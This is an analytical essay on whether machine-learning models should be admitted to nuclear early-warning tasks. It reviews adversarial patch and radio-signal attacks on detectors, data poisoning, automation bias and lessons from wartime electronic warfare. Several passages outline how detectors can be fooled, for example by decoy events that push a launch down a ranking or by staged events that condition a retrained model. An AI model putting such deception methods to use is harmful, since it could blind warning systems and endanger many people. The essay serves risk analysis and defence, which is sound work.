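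**Resolution limited the Jeep patches more than height did.** The patches stopped working when the Jeep filled so little of the picture that their details blurred. A surveillance camera with a longer lens could capture both the Jeep and the patch clearly from much farther away. The football-field estimate therefore holds only if Blue's model can recognise a vehicle from very few pixels, as Zhang and colleagues advise Blue to aim for.

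The gap in results between the digital and printed patches also has more than one cause. The team pasted the digital patches into the detectors' training images but tested the printed ones on a desert property, a setting that two of the three detectors had not been designed for. None of the detectors had a category for Jeeps, and one often misclassified the Jeep as a building even without a patch.

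**Retraining comes after the attack.** The radar model recovered because the team knew exactly what kind of reflector Red was using and where Red had put it. In practice, someone must first notice the deception, and Zhang and colleagues concede that this puts Blue at a disadvantage, because an attack that hides something is meant to pass unnoticed. In a search that lasts for weeks, Blue may still have time to notice and retrain. A nuclear warning system might first encounter a deception during the attack it is supposed to report, with less than half an hour to react.

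A search for a vehicle differs from missile warning, and some of the differences favour the defender. A missile in flight is hard to cover with patches, and an infrared satellite detects its exhaust plume rather than its paintwork. But Zhang and colleagues studied only missed detections, and their main worry about false ones was that they would waste the time of Blue's analysts. In nuclear warning, a false detection could contribute to a decision to launch. The study's results do not show how hard it would be to make a model report an attack that is not happening.

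Their reason for leaving out digital attacks is also weaker for nuclear warning. An intruder in a surveillance network might well prefer to wreck it. But shutting down a warning system on the eve of an attack would give the attack away, so an intruder would have reason to make the model quietly stop recognising launches instead. The team also did not test data poisoning.

### Field tests since 2022

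RAND's experiments are now several years old, and researchers have kept trying to make physical attacks work. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) is the closest match to the Jeep test. The detector was YOLOv3, a well-known but older design, and the attacker had complete knowledge of it. The field tests used three cars with printed patches, filmed from a tenth-floor height of about 40 metres (130 feet) and from a drone at about 60 metres (200 feet). Both are well above the height at which RAND's patches stopped working.

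In footage from 40 metres, a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof lowered the detector's confidence that it was seeing a car to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal level. In footage from 60 metres, confidence fell to between 21 and 75 percent of normal, depending on the car and the light. Whether the detector would have missed the car depends on the confidence threshold its operator sets for reporting one.

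So 100 feet is not a general limit, though the evidence for this may be older than RAND's report. The caption of Woo and Lee's table of field results cites a conference paper that Du and colleagues presented in January 2022, and the measurements may come from that paper.

In other respects, Woo and Lee agree with RAND. In computer tests, strips laid around the car worked best, reducing the detector's confidence by 86 percent. Outdoors, the same kind of strip did worse than the sheet on the roof, perhaps because of small placement errors and changes of viewpoint. Crude methods may also account for much of the effect. In a digital test, the optimised roof patch lowered the detector's mean average precision from 56 to 6, but a patch with a random pattern lowered it to 20. Covering the roof therefore accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost.

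A radio experiment points the other way. Some systems detect drones by turning their radio transmissions into pictures that a learned model examines. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) calculated a signal to hide one type of drone and broadcast it while the drone was transmitting, at about a tenth of the strength of the drone's own signal. This raised the rate at which five detectors missed the drone from less than 10 percent to between 71.5 and 100 percent. The detectors still recognised most of the other drones nearby.

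Random noise of the same strength made almost no difference in the computer tests. RAND found the reverse with voices, where plain static did more harm than the calculated noise. Whether a crude or a careful attack works better evidently depends on the model and the signal, so RAND's result is not a general rule.

Attackers' knowledge of the detector also mattered more than in RAND's picture test. For the same drone, detectors normally scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Attackers with full access reduced those scores to 0.08 or less, while attackers who had never seen the detector's design reduced them only to between 0.33 and 0.64. That supports RAND's advice to keep models secret. In the broadcast test, Gazit and colleagues had partial knowledge. They knew which five designs might be in use, but calculated their signal using substitute models trained on other recordings.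 They call the work a proof of concept, which is fair because they ran the test in an office with idling drones at most seven metres from the antenna.

Other recent tests fit the same pattern. Volunteers in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) wore printed patterns that hid them from ground-level surveillance cameras, with high success rates over 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an attack on drones that follow a person by camera, in which the attacker points a patterned umbrella at the drone. In simulations, the attack tolerated an aiming error of about 10 degrees and grew weaker as the angle increased. A person can point an umbrella at a drone overhead, but it is hard to aim a pattern at a sensor without knowing its position, which was RAND's point about viewing angles.

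A US military programme should produce better evidence. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, writes that researchers usually test such attacks under far more controlled conditions than a battlefield offers, that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, and that the risks are therefore "largely unknown". Its SABER programme will assemble a team to attack AI-enabled ground and air vehicles. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the attackers will receive different amounts of information about their targets and must consider several sensors at once, such as colour and thermal cameras. RAND's optimism depends on both how much attackers know and whether they face several sensors.

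The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that researchers have not fully explored how an enemy might combine several kinds of attack. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, the programme should last about two years. DARPA does not appear to have published results yet.

The later tests weaken RAND's claims about distance and crude methods but support its claim that attacks are much less effective in the physical world. All of these tests concern cars, people or small drones at short range, and none involves a missile, an early-warning radar or an infrared satellite.

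### Who applies this reasoning to nuclear warning?

Hardly anyone argues, at least in public, that adversarial attack is a manageable engineering risk in nuclear warning. People who want machine learning used there mostly cite its benefits and say little about adversarial attack.

Chris McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on American and Russian nuclear arms control, and later worked for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and at the White House. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast, he calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control, and communications) profoundly wrong. He thinks AI has to be used throughout nuclear command and control, and expects it to be hugely beneficial for early warning and detection, but he says the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president.

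McGuire draws this line by weighing benefits against drawbacks. He argues that keeping a person in charge of the first launch decision has only a small drawback, perhaps a few very stressful minutes, while handing it to a machine would add a great deal of risk for almost no gain. He sees a large gain in using machine learning for detection but does not estimate the risk, so his argument covers the errors a model might catch but not how many an opponent might cause.

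NSCAI had taken a similar position in its 2021 final report. The chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* supports AI in warning in one footnote to its recommendation that humans keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commission thought that combining data from several sensors could validate what a single sensor had detected and potentially eliminate false detections.

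The commission knew about adversarial attacks. Siva Kumar and Anderson quote its warning, from the same report, that the threat "is not hypothetical" and already affects commercial systems. But the commission gave no reason in the footnote to think that a warning model would withstand them. Its closest approach to an engineering argument was a general judgment about AI-enabled weapons, which do not include warning systems. It judged that existing Pentagon procedures can ensure that such weapons are safe and reliable.

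Pranay Vaddi, McGuire's partner in the conversation, comes closest to RAND's reasoning. He was the National Security Council's senior official for arms control and now works at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, though he spoke for himself. Vaddi raises the concern that an opponent might plant deepfakes or other false information in a nuclear decision process that uses AI. He calls this "a different flavor of an existing problem", since nuclear command already has to defend against cyberattack, and thinks scholars may have focused on it a little too much. McGuire adds that AI can also help expose fakes, and that he sees little about the problem that is unique to nuclear weapons.

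This is the same general idea as RAND's, but ChinaTalk's two guests discuss forged information, not a sensor model that an opponent deceives through its inputs. Vaddi also considers the concern excessive because AI is entering nuclear decision support slowly and in a limited way, which could change.

Other specialists are more worried about speed. Participants in workshops described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) broadly agreed that AI is already part of nuclear command, mainly in early warning and signals processing. They did not specify learned models, and rule-based software also counts as AI. Presenters were more concerned about outputs that support a rapid decision and that nobody can validate than about outputs that people can check without time pressure. RAND's imaginary Blue faces the less worrying case, because it has people to review each detection and no incoming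 missile.

One could still make a decent case for extending RAND's argument to nuclear warning. An attacker would have to deceive the model about many missiles at once, from a great distance, and without rehearsing against the real system. The attacker could instead jam the radars, damage the satellites or break into the network, which would threaten a warning system with or without a learned model. If an attacker would choose these blunter methods anyway, the model adds little opportunity for attack. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that a painted pattern could help a missile evade a satellite.

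It is a weaker answer to simple changes like those that defeated the voice model. Siva Kumar and Anderson describe an experimental US Air Force model for detecting surface-to-surface missiles. It was 90 percent accurate at first but about 25 percent accurate in field tests, even though nobody was trying to deceive it. Its accuracy fell because it had learned only from missiles at an oblique angle and the testers showed it vertical ones.

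The Air Force never deployed the model, and more varied training data might have fixed it, so a supporter of the engineering view can fairly count the episode as a success for testing. But an attacker chooses its missile's path, and may be able to avoid using an unusual path in any test launch the defender can observe.

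## The case for admitting learned models to some warning tasks under conditions

The Air Force's experimental missile detector was wrong about three times in four in its field tests. The harm those errors would have done in service depends on how the detector was used. They would have been a nuisance if it had only suggested where an analyst should look first, but they could have hidden an attack if it had been the only link between a sensor and a commander.

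Many analysts start from this difference and would decide case by case, based on what task the model performs, who or what checks it, and what happens if it fails.

### Tasks, checks and failures

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, accept much of the technical case for exclusion, including the lack of any known fix for adversarial vulnerability. But they conclude only that learned models are too immature to work "independent of human control" in high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations, which leaves room for a model whose output a person reviews.

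Horowitz and his co-authors are much more hopeful about using automated tools to detect unusual military activity than about combining the signs into an estimate of how likely a first strike is. Such tools could scan large amounts of data, and some kinds of machine learning can flag an anomaly even when nobody has specified what to look for. But a model would have no real first strikes to learn from, so it could at best report that something is out of the ordinary. Even accurate observations might not settle the question, because a country preparing to strike first can look much like one that fears a strike and is preparing to launch under attack.

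They also think more advanced automation could reduce false alarms. However, by "automation" they generally mean rule-based software, so this is at most indirect support for a learned model.

The US State Department's arms control bureau commissioned CNA, an American research organisation, to study the same questions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) sketched the AI-equipped nuclear forces that the United States, Russia and China might have around 2035. They then held two one-day workshops in which specialists discussed how those forces might interact in a crisis.

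McDonnell and his team see both benefits and dangers in using AI for early warning. In the Cuban missile crisis, senior officials learned of Soviet forces on the island at least 36 hours after a spy plane photographed them, because analysts had to receive, process and interpret the film. McDonnell and his team suggest that an AI system might have shortened the delay. But they also imagine an early-warning system that reports a likely attack after a technical fault cuts its contact with several sensors.

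The two examples differ in how much time people have to catch a mistake. An analyst can look again the next morning if a model misreads a photograph of a missile site, but somebody has to notice almost at once if it misreads the silence of several sensors when missiles may be 15 minutes away.

McDonnell and colleagues decline to say whether AI will make nuclear operations safer or more dangerous overall, since that depends on what each country does and how. They add that states often cannot get the benefits without first solving problems with training data, human skills and trust. This is sensible, but it does little to help an official who has to approve or reject a particular system.

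The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers a more compact test in *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), by Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl and two colleagues. The report ties the risk of any particular use to three factors: what role humans play, how far the AI system becomes a single point of failure, and how AI affects the balance between offence and defence.

A person is "in the loop" if the system must wait for that person's approval, and "on the loop" if it acts by itself while the person supervises and can intervene. In a warning centre, an officer's role also depends on whether they see the sensor data or only the model's conclusion.

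A single point of failure is a component whose failure brings down the whole system. A learned model becomes one if every route from the sensors to the commander passes through it, however many sensors there are. If a fusion model combines satellite and radar reports into a single assessment for the commander, deceiving that model may be enough to deceive the commander. A model that supplies one of several assessments is less dangerous, provided the others don't depend on it.

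The balance between offence and defence concerns whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. It covers much more than warning, since AI may also help a state find an opponent's hidden missiles or break into its networks. For a warning model, the relevant question is whether the people trying to deceive it will improve faster than the people protecting it.

A warning centre can decide what its officers see and how its systems connect, but it cannot control this balance and may be unable to measure it. Two years before the CNAS report, McDonnell and colleagues wrote that scholars of international relations had largely abandoned a theory that explained the risk of war by whether the weapons of the time favoured attack or defence. The scholars could not agree on which weapons favoured attack and which favoured defence. Barbed wire, for example, helps defenders, but it also helps an attacker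 hold captured ground.

The same difficulty affects adversarial attacks, because a program that searches for a model's weaknesses is useful to both attackers and the owner's testers. The balance between the two is therefore a poor test for whether to admit a model, though it is a good reason to review the model regularly after admitting it.

### Deception as one danger among several

Analysts who favour admitting learned models under conditions take deliberate manipulation seriously, but not all make it their main concern. Horowitz and his co-authors come closest, since spoofing and poisoning are the first weaknesses they name when they call the technology immature. McDonnell's team put adversary action last among five technical dangers, after poor performance, unexpected interactions between AI systems, unsuitable training data, and a poor match between the tool and the task. They warn that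 AI could open new routes of attack, but the only one they describe there is corrupted training data.

Publications from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute differ widely in how much weight they give to manipulation. Avin and Amadae, in a chapter of its 2019 volume, cited the new vulnerabilities as a reason for a ban. Vladislav Chernavskikh, in the 2024 background paper *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, treats them as one of several obstacles that may slow or limit adoption.

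He first argues that advanced models are unreliable because they can confidently state falsehoods. The CIA's chief technology officer suggested treating generative AI like a "crazy, drunk friend". He then discusses how difficult it is to trace a model's reasoning to its answer. Under cybersecurity, he covers poisoned data and manipulated inputs, and he considers the defences against them generally inadequate. He later discusses the shortage of good data, which is especially severe for nuclear crises.

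This order makes sense for the models that concern him most, the very large ones behind chatbots. A model that recognises missile plumes would probably be much smaller and would not invent facts in prose, though it could still misidentify what its sensors detected. Manipulated inputs and poisoned data threaten both kinds. Deception should therefore rank higher for sensor models in nuclear warning than it does in SIPRI's 2024 paper.

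Chernavskikh also reports that some experts expect states to keep using rule-based AI for nuclear purposes because the consequences of failure are so grave. Rule-based AI would also be a natural default for anyone who found the conditions for a learned model too hard to meet.

A year later he and three co-authors published a longer SIPRI report, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025). Its discussion of warning begins with false positives and false negatives, which it describes as particularly dangerous when a system is immature or insufficiently tested, and then covers opacity and the lack of historical data. The report lists corrupted training data among governments' worries and explains that opacity makes this problem worse because the corruption may go unnoticed.

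They also write that the lack of data on nuclear crises compels reliance on large language models, which generate text. It's hard to see why this would hold for sensor warning. A plume classifier can be trained on test launches, and neither it nor a language model can be trained on data from a real nuclear exchange.

How much weight to give deception matters because measures that reduce a model's ordinary mistakes may do little against deliberate deception, or may even make it easier. Suppose a warning centre has too few examples of foreign launches to train a model well, so it collects more. The model should make fewer ordinary mistakes, but the foreign government now has more chances to supply misleading examples.

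Strengthening a learned system against adversarial attack often reduces its ability to detect new threats, according to SIPRI's 2024 paper. The research behind this claim concerns cyber defence, so it may not apply exactly to missile warning. But a warning model could face the same trade-off, since it must resist inputs an opponent has designed to deceive it and still recognise the plume of a missile nobody has seen before. An official who asks only for "reliability testing" could approve a model that handles familiar launches very well but fails at either task.

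### A classifier that only ranks

To illustrate the conditions, suppose a warning centre adds a learned model that scores each infrared event by how closely it resembles a missile plume, then sorts the events for a human watch officer. The model cannot delete an event, raise an alarm or send anything to a commander.

Horowitz and his co-authors would have little reason to reject the classifier outright, because it helps the officer with a large volume of data and leaves the officer in control. Human involvement, one of CNAS's factors, also counts in its favour. Whether it is a single point of failure depends on the surrounding system. If the existing detection software can still alert the officer directly, and the radars report separately, deceiving the classifier will not stop their warnings. If the centre retires the old software because the new model performs better, the classifier fails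 CNAS's test. The balance between offence and defence does not decide the matter, for the reasons given above.

McDonnell's criteria provisionally support admitting the classifier. His team consider image recognition very well suited to AI. They would worry more about the data, since nearly all recorded launches took place in peacetime and a real attack might look different. They would also want to know who or what receives the ranking. One of their examples is a model that overweights routine movements of an opponent's forces and passes its conclusion to a second model, which summarises the evidence for leaders. If a fusion system read the classifier's scores automatically, the classifier would do more than rank events for an officer.

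The answer from the SIPRI work is less definite. The obstacles Chernavskikh identifies would justify hard questions about manipulated inputs and about whether rule-based software could do the job nearly as well. Su and colleagues would ask whether deciding the order in which an officer sees events is an action that must remain under human oversight. They write that states have not yet defined which actions must, so their approach cannot settle the case until governments do.

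The classifier would probably meet these criteria, provided that other alarms can reach the officer without passing through it and that the officer actually checks its output.

However, limiting a model to ranking events gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose the satellites record 60 events in ten minutes and the officer needs 15 seconds to examine each. The officer has time for only the top 40, and nobody looks at the last 20. Even though the model cannot delete anything, an opponent can hide a launch by pushing it below fortieth place.

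With only 20 events, the officer can look at them all in five minutes. At worst, a bad ranking puts the real launch last, so the officer gets to it 4 minutes and 45 seconds late. That delay is serious when the total warning time may be 15 minutes, but the officer still sees the launch. Whether the model sorts or filters events therefore depends on the officer's workload, which an opponent could raise by creating many harmless events at the right moment.

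Keeping the existing software as an independent alarm mostly solves this problem, since any launch it detects still reaches the officer whatever the classifier does. The classifier could still give a harmless fire a very high score, and an officer might believe it. The arrangement is fairly safe because the classifier's role is so limited, but it also prevents the classifier from suppressing the old software's false reports. Supporters hope for fewer false alarms as one of the main benefits of using a learned model.

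McDonnell and colleagues cite a more ambitious proposal from Jaganath Sankaran for a system that could indicate that no launch is happening when everyone fears an attack. Such a system might have supported Petrov in 1983. It would also be an attractive target for a country about to launch, which would only need to trick it into reporting that no launch was happening. This danger is more tolerable for a state whose forces could survive a first strike because, as Horowitz and his co-authors point out, missing an attack would do it less harm.

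### Whether the officer really checks

All of these arrangements depend on a person noticing when the model is wrong. There is evidence that people trust machines both too little and too much.

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) describes a tabletop exercise that Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues ran for the Institute for Security and Technology. The State Department's arms control bureau also sponsored the project, which brought together AI researchers and senior American officials. Players advised a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. The organisers introduced AI in stages, first into single systems, then into data fusion, decision support and finally targeting. As they did so, an adversary matched the players' systems and the decision support came under attack.

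The players discounted the AI tools' output and trusted human sources more. Wehsener and her co-authors did not measure the size of this gap, and they recommend further study. Part of the distrust came from fear of data poisoning. Players kept asking how they could be sure it had not already happened, especially when they depended on one system that combined several data streams. Some suggested going back to the last dataset they trusted, but others wondered whether this was technically possible.

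They also debated whether human sources deserved their advantage. Some argued that decision-makers have learned how much to doubt a human report but not an algorithm's output. Several others warned that people may overestimate the accuracy of intelligence from human sources.

There is other evidence that people can be too suspicious of algorithms. Horowitz and colleagues describe experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people preferred human forecasters even after watching an algorithm do better. People also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human when each made mistakes.

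But Horowitz and his co-authors give equally good evidence of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. In flight-simulator experiments, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid tended to make more mistakes. They were more likely to miss problems the aid did not point out, and they tended to follow it even when their training suggested the aircraft might be in danger. A watch officer with a ranking classifier could likewise overlook a real launch near the bottom of the list or believe a false one at the top.

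A military example is closer to nuclear warning. Early in the Iraq War, in 2003, American crews of Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. In both cases a human had the final say over whether to fire. Army investigators found that automation bias had contributed, and that Patriot crews had a culture of "trusting the system without question".

The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile if trust changes with experience. Horowitz and his co-authors write that people are slow to trust a machine, but become more willing to surrender their judgment to it once they believe it works. The systems in the tabletop exercise were imaginary and had no track record. The players also had AI researchers with them asking awkward technical questions, and Wehsener and colleagues think the results would probably have been very different without the researchers. A watch officer would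 use a real classifier on every shift, perhaps for years, and would usually see it get things right.

For that officer, the simulator experiments and the Patriot shootdowns are probably a better guide than the exercise, but they are still imperfect evidence because none of them involved an opponent deliberately deceiving a learned model.

Automation bias could remove most of the protection that an officer's review provides. Suppose the model is wrong in 1 case out of 1,000, and an officer who checks its answers misses 1 in 100 of its errors. If the officer checks every case, an error gets through once in 100,000 cases. If the officer instead accepts the model's answer without checking 90 percent of the time, an error gets through about once in 1,100 cases, only slightly less often than with no officer.

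The effect is stronger if an opponent can choose the input, because the model's usual error rate no longer gives any protection. If the opponent has made the model fail, an officer who always checks might let the deception through 1 time in 100, while one who accepts the model's answer without checking 90 percent of the time would let it through about 90 times in 100. These numbers are invented, but in general a long record of good performance can make a model more dangerous to rely on if it leads people to stop checking.

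Distrusting the model does not solve the problem, because an officer who ignores it also loses its correct warnings. Wehsener's players feared that leaders would mistrust a system when it was right and trust it when it was wrong. Her team also mentions the "liar's dividend" an attacker can gain by poisoning data, which may leave leaders unable to decide what to believe. Suspected poisoning might have some of the same effect even if the data were sound. An opponent could also provoke a few harmless errors in the weeks before an attack so that officers lose confidence in the model and disregard its warning of the attack itself.

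Better displays and training could help officers avoid trusting a warning system blindly. In 1983, Petrov faced a siren and a large red screen that flashed "launch" and "missile strike", while the system reported an attack with its highest level of confidence. He later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. Horowitz and his co-authors argue that a display closer to the actual measurement, which in Petrov's case was a "flash", would encourage less blind trust. A plume classifier could show how an event's brightness changed over time, without labelling it a launch. But the officer would then need time to interpret the measurement.

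In the first minutes after a launch, the officer may also have only the same infrared data to check the ranking against. A person might still see through a manipulation that confuses the model, especially if it consists of many tiny changes. But if the opponent has produced something that looks like a launch to people too, rechecking the same data will not help.

Technical participants in the exercise were more comfortable with an algorithm that suggests a hypothesis for people to verify than with one whose output counts as verification. The ranking classifier is the more acceptable kind as long as a high rank only prompts the officer to investigate. If officers come to treat a high rank as confirmation, the classifier becomes the less acceptable kind, even though its software is the same.

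McDonnell's team warn that people who rely on AI for a long time may stop looking at its output critically and notice only obvious malfunctions. They also describe a simpler misunderstanding, in which a leader asks an AI system whether an enemy nuclear attack is "likely". The system answers yes, using the word for any probability above 50 percent, but the leader takes it to mean something closer to certainty. The leader draws a dangerous conclusion even though the model worked correctly.

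People can also corrupt a system's data before it produces anything, even without interference from a foreign opponent. During the Cold War, the KGB developed VRYAN, a computer program meant to tell Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched their leaders' belief in American aggression, and the program's assessments then strengthened that belief.

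Having a human in the loop is therefore a rather weak condition unless somebody tests the human as well as the model. Patriot crews now practise scenarios like those of 2003. A warning centre could go further by inserting simulated events that the classifier has ranked wrongly and counting how many of the errors its officers catch. It could also have officers work some shifts without the ranking to keep up their skills. The results would not show how officers would behave in a real attack, but they would be more informative than a document that assigns someone to review the classifier's output.

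### Who will set and keep the conditions?

Supporters of conditional use identify the relevant factors better than they set thresholds for them. CNAS recommends developing policy and technical criteria for exactly how and when to keep humans in the loop on nuclear-related processes. That is sensible, but it implies that adequate criteria don't yet exist. Horowitz and his co-authors acknowledge the deeper difficulty that the possible consequences of nuclear war make it hard to estimate how safe is safe enough.

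Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states take modest first steps, such as identifying which attributes of AI systems they find destabilising and backing general principles with safety standards and testing. The researchers do not expect quick agreement. Governments broadly support human control over nuclear decisions, but they disagree about what "human control" means.

Competition between states may undermine even good conditions. Horowitz and his co-authors expect that countries will accept riskier kinds of automation if they doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Su and colleagues add that fear of falling behind could push states towards deeper integration, and players in the tabletop exercise worried that adversaries would skip testing to get their systems into service. McDonnell's team warn that if each side adopts AI to decide faster, all of them could end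 up with less time. Having less time would weaken the human check, which is the safeguard that most supporters of conditional use rely on.

A defender of conditions can reply that a government frightened enough to drop the human check would probably drop a ban too. This is largely right, but a ban is easier to verify than a human check. An inspector with access to a warning centre can find out whether it uses a learned model, but would find it much harder to tell whether an officer still thinks independently of the model.

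The exercise offers a small example of how a condition might fail to hold. Some of Wehsener and colleagues' players were willing to test AI systems during a crisis but not to use them. Some players were also willing to leave the systems switched on, to learn how accurate they were by comparing their output with events. In a real crisis, that would put an unproven model's output in front of the people who had agreed not to rely on it.

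## Whether nuclear warning resembles electronic warfare

Even if an officer catches a model's mistake, an opponent still knows how to fool the model. People who see adversarial attack as a manageable risk expect engineers to repair the model, much as armed forces repaired radars and radios after an enemy had learned to defeat them. They compare adversarial attack to electronic warfare, in which each side jams, spoofs and deceives the other's radars, radios and sensors and defends its own. If the comparison holds, engineers can keep repairing the weakness, which makes it a poor reason for a ban.

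Zhang and colleagues drew the comparison in 2022. In the Second World War, they write, the Allied and Axis powers played cat and mouse with radio and radar. The advantage came from speed in recognising that the enemy had defeated a device, pulling it out of use and issuing a new one. They expect both sides to fail in a conflict that involves AI, probably often, and the side that reacts faster to do better. They also estimated how long each step would take for an AI system under attack:

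| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Noticing the attack | Highly variable; depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts |
| Devising a fix | Days to weeks |
| Installing new software | Hours |
| Retraining people | Weeks |

The estimate for software may be too short for nuclear warning, where engineers could install an update in hours but certifying it might take much longer.

### How fast each side adapted

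For the wartime history, Zhang and colleagues cite Alfred Price, a historian who had been an electronics officer in the Royal Air Force. In a talk printed in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003), Price described how Britain tried to jam the radio beams that guided German bombers at night.

A British aircraft first picked up the beams in June 1940. Churchill ordered a jamming unit, which was ready two months later. By the autumn one German unit had a more accurate beam system, X-Gerät, and British engineers built a jammer for that too. On the night of 14 November the unit led a raid on Coventry that killed more than 500 people. The jammer on its route had no effect because it sent out a tone of 1,500 hertz and X-Gerät used 2,000, so the German receivers could filter the jamming out. Intelligence officers found the mistake by examining a captured receiver, engineers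 corrected the jammers, and later raids did less damage.

Price came to doubt this example of the cycle. Decades later he asked half a dozen of the German unit's radio operators about the jamming, and none remembered hearing it. The officer who had set up the beams explained that his unit switched on decoy beams early, for the British to jam, and the real ones only minutes before the bombers reached their target. In the unit's raid reports, Price found only four occasions when jamming had worked. He now thought Coventry had burned so badly because the night was clear, the moon was full, the guns were weak and many of the buildings were timber.

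British intelligence had credited its countermeasure with a success that was mostly due to other things, and Price himself had repeated the mistake. In 1944 the RAF was wrongly convinced that the Germans were jamming one type of night-fighter radar, and it retuned all the sets in the group that used them over Germany. "Highly variable" therefore includes the possibility that a defender may miss a deception or may spend time countering one that doesn't exist.

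Other failures are obvious at once. In July 1943 the RAF began dropping metal foil strips, code-named Window, to confuse German radars. Jack Furner, a wartime bomber navigator who spoke at the same Royal Air Force Historical Society seminar, recalled that the RAF had been losing about 5 percent of its aircraft per raid. On the first night with Window, over Hamburg, it lost 12 aircraft out of more than 700, or about 1.5 percent. It lost 17 on the second raid, 27 on the third, and later that summer 40 out of 600 over Peenemünde, nearly 7 percent. Window remained useful, but its greatest advantage lasted only weeks because the Germans learned to tell foil from aircraft by its speed and gave their fighter pilots more freedom to hunt.

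Armies in Ukraine now adapt about that fast, or faster. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at CNA, estimated that Russians and Ukrainians were developing new drones and defences against them on a cycle of two weeks to three months, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The war correspondent David Kirichenko put the cycle at a few months, and sometimes a few weeks. *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) reports that Ukraine has cut development that would typically take years to weeks or even days.

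These are observers' estimates. The closest thing to a measurement is for GMLRS, an American guided rocket that Ukraine fires at Russian targets. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, a news report on research by the Royal United Services Institute in London, gives Ukrainian military figures for the share of rockets that hit. That share fell from nearly 70 percent in 2022 to about 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8 percent in 2025. Russian air defence took years to improve this much. A network of radars and interceptors resembles a missile warning system more closely than a small drone does, so its slower pace of improvement is probably the better guide.

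The Ukrainian and Russian armies can adapt because they fight each other repeatedly. *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes Ukrainian units that learn from each engagement and pass the lessons to headquarters. Russian forces, which tactical leaders consider marginally ahead, record successful new methods and share them along the whole front.

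Failures in electronic warfare are also often easy to notice. According to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*, Ukrainian drone radios diagnose jamming in real time and can switch channels automatically. Its technical experts judged Russian electronic warfare far better at drowning signals in noise than at systematic spoofing. This supports RAND's view that real opponents tend to prefer crude methods. It also means some of the fast adaptation in Ukraine is a response to interference that operators notice immediately. A subtle deception of a learned model could last much longer.

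### Learning from a failure that comes only once

The cycle protects a defender who survives the first deception, notices it, works out how the enemy did it, and fields a fix before the enemy repeats it. A defender in a long campaign can reasonably hope to do this.

If an enemy makes *N* attacks and a trick works on the first *k*, until the defender installs a fix, the trick succeeds in a fraction *k*/*N* of the attacks. With 100 attacks and a defender who needs three of them to find a fix, it succeeds 3 percent of the time. A faster defender can reduce that to 1 percent but no lower, because *k* is at least 1 if the trick works at all. In a nuclear war that opens with a single large attack, *N* is also 1, so the speed of the repair makes no difference.

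RAND's estimates lead to the same conclusion. If the staff noticed a deception instantly, devised a fix in one day and installed it in one hour, the repair would take 25 hours. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023), an essay by a naval officer and three co-authors, allows 25 minutes for everything from satellite detection to the president's decision, so the repair would take 60 times as long. The fictional warning officer in the essay has less than two minutes to evaluate an alarm and report it.

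Warning centres can still learn from failures they survive. The Pentagon could write its guidance on using two kinds of sensor after the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 because nobody had launched anything. If an opponent tricked a learned model into raising a false alarm in peacetime, and officers recognised it as false, engineers could use the recording to repair the model. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that decoys give the defender examples for retraining. Engineers would not have the same opportunity after an attack that the model failed to report.

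Whether a government can survive such a failure also depends on what it plans to do with the warning. Falcone and colleagues would replace launch under attack with "decide under attack", a posture proposed by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. The president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American silo missiles would probably survive a first strike. Manipulation of the model is less dangerous when the president can wait, since further sensor reports, or the explosions themselves, will show whether the attack is real. However, this protection comes from relying less on the model, since engineers would still have no time to repair it.

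Learning quickly is also risky. On the night of 17 August 1944, the RAF sent a feint towards Kiel, and German night fighters took off in large numbers to meet an attack that never came. The following night, the real bombers flew to Bremen over much the same area. According to Furner, the Germans ignored them because they took them for another feint. The defenders had noticed the trick and adapted within a day, as the RAF wanted. The RAF called this "conditioning". An opponent could do the same to a warning model that engineers retrain quickly on recent events, by staging some of those events.

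### The attacker's first attempt

The best reply to the argument about first failures is probably that the attacker also has only one attempt, and may never have tried the method on the real warning system.

The jammer near Coventry failed on its most important night because its builders had one number wrong. Window worked the first time it was used. Its strips were about half as long as the wavelength of the German radars that directed guns and searchlights, and anyone who could receive those radars' signals could measure that wavelength. An untested deception seems most likely to succeed when it depends on something the attacker can observe from outside. The small changes that will fool a learned model depend on its weights, which an outsider cannot see, so an outsider would have to work from a stand-in model.

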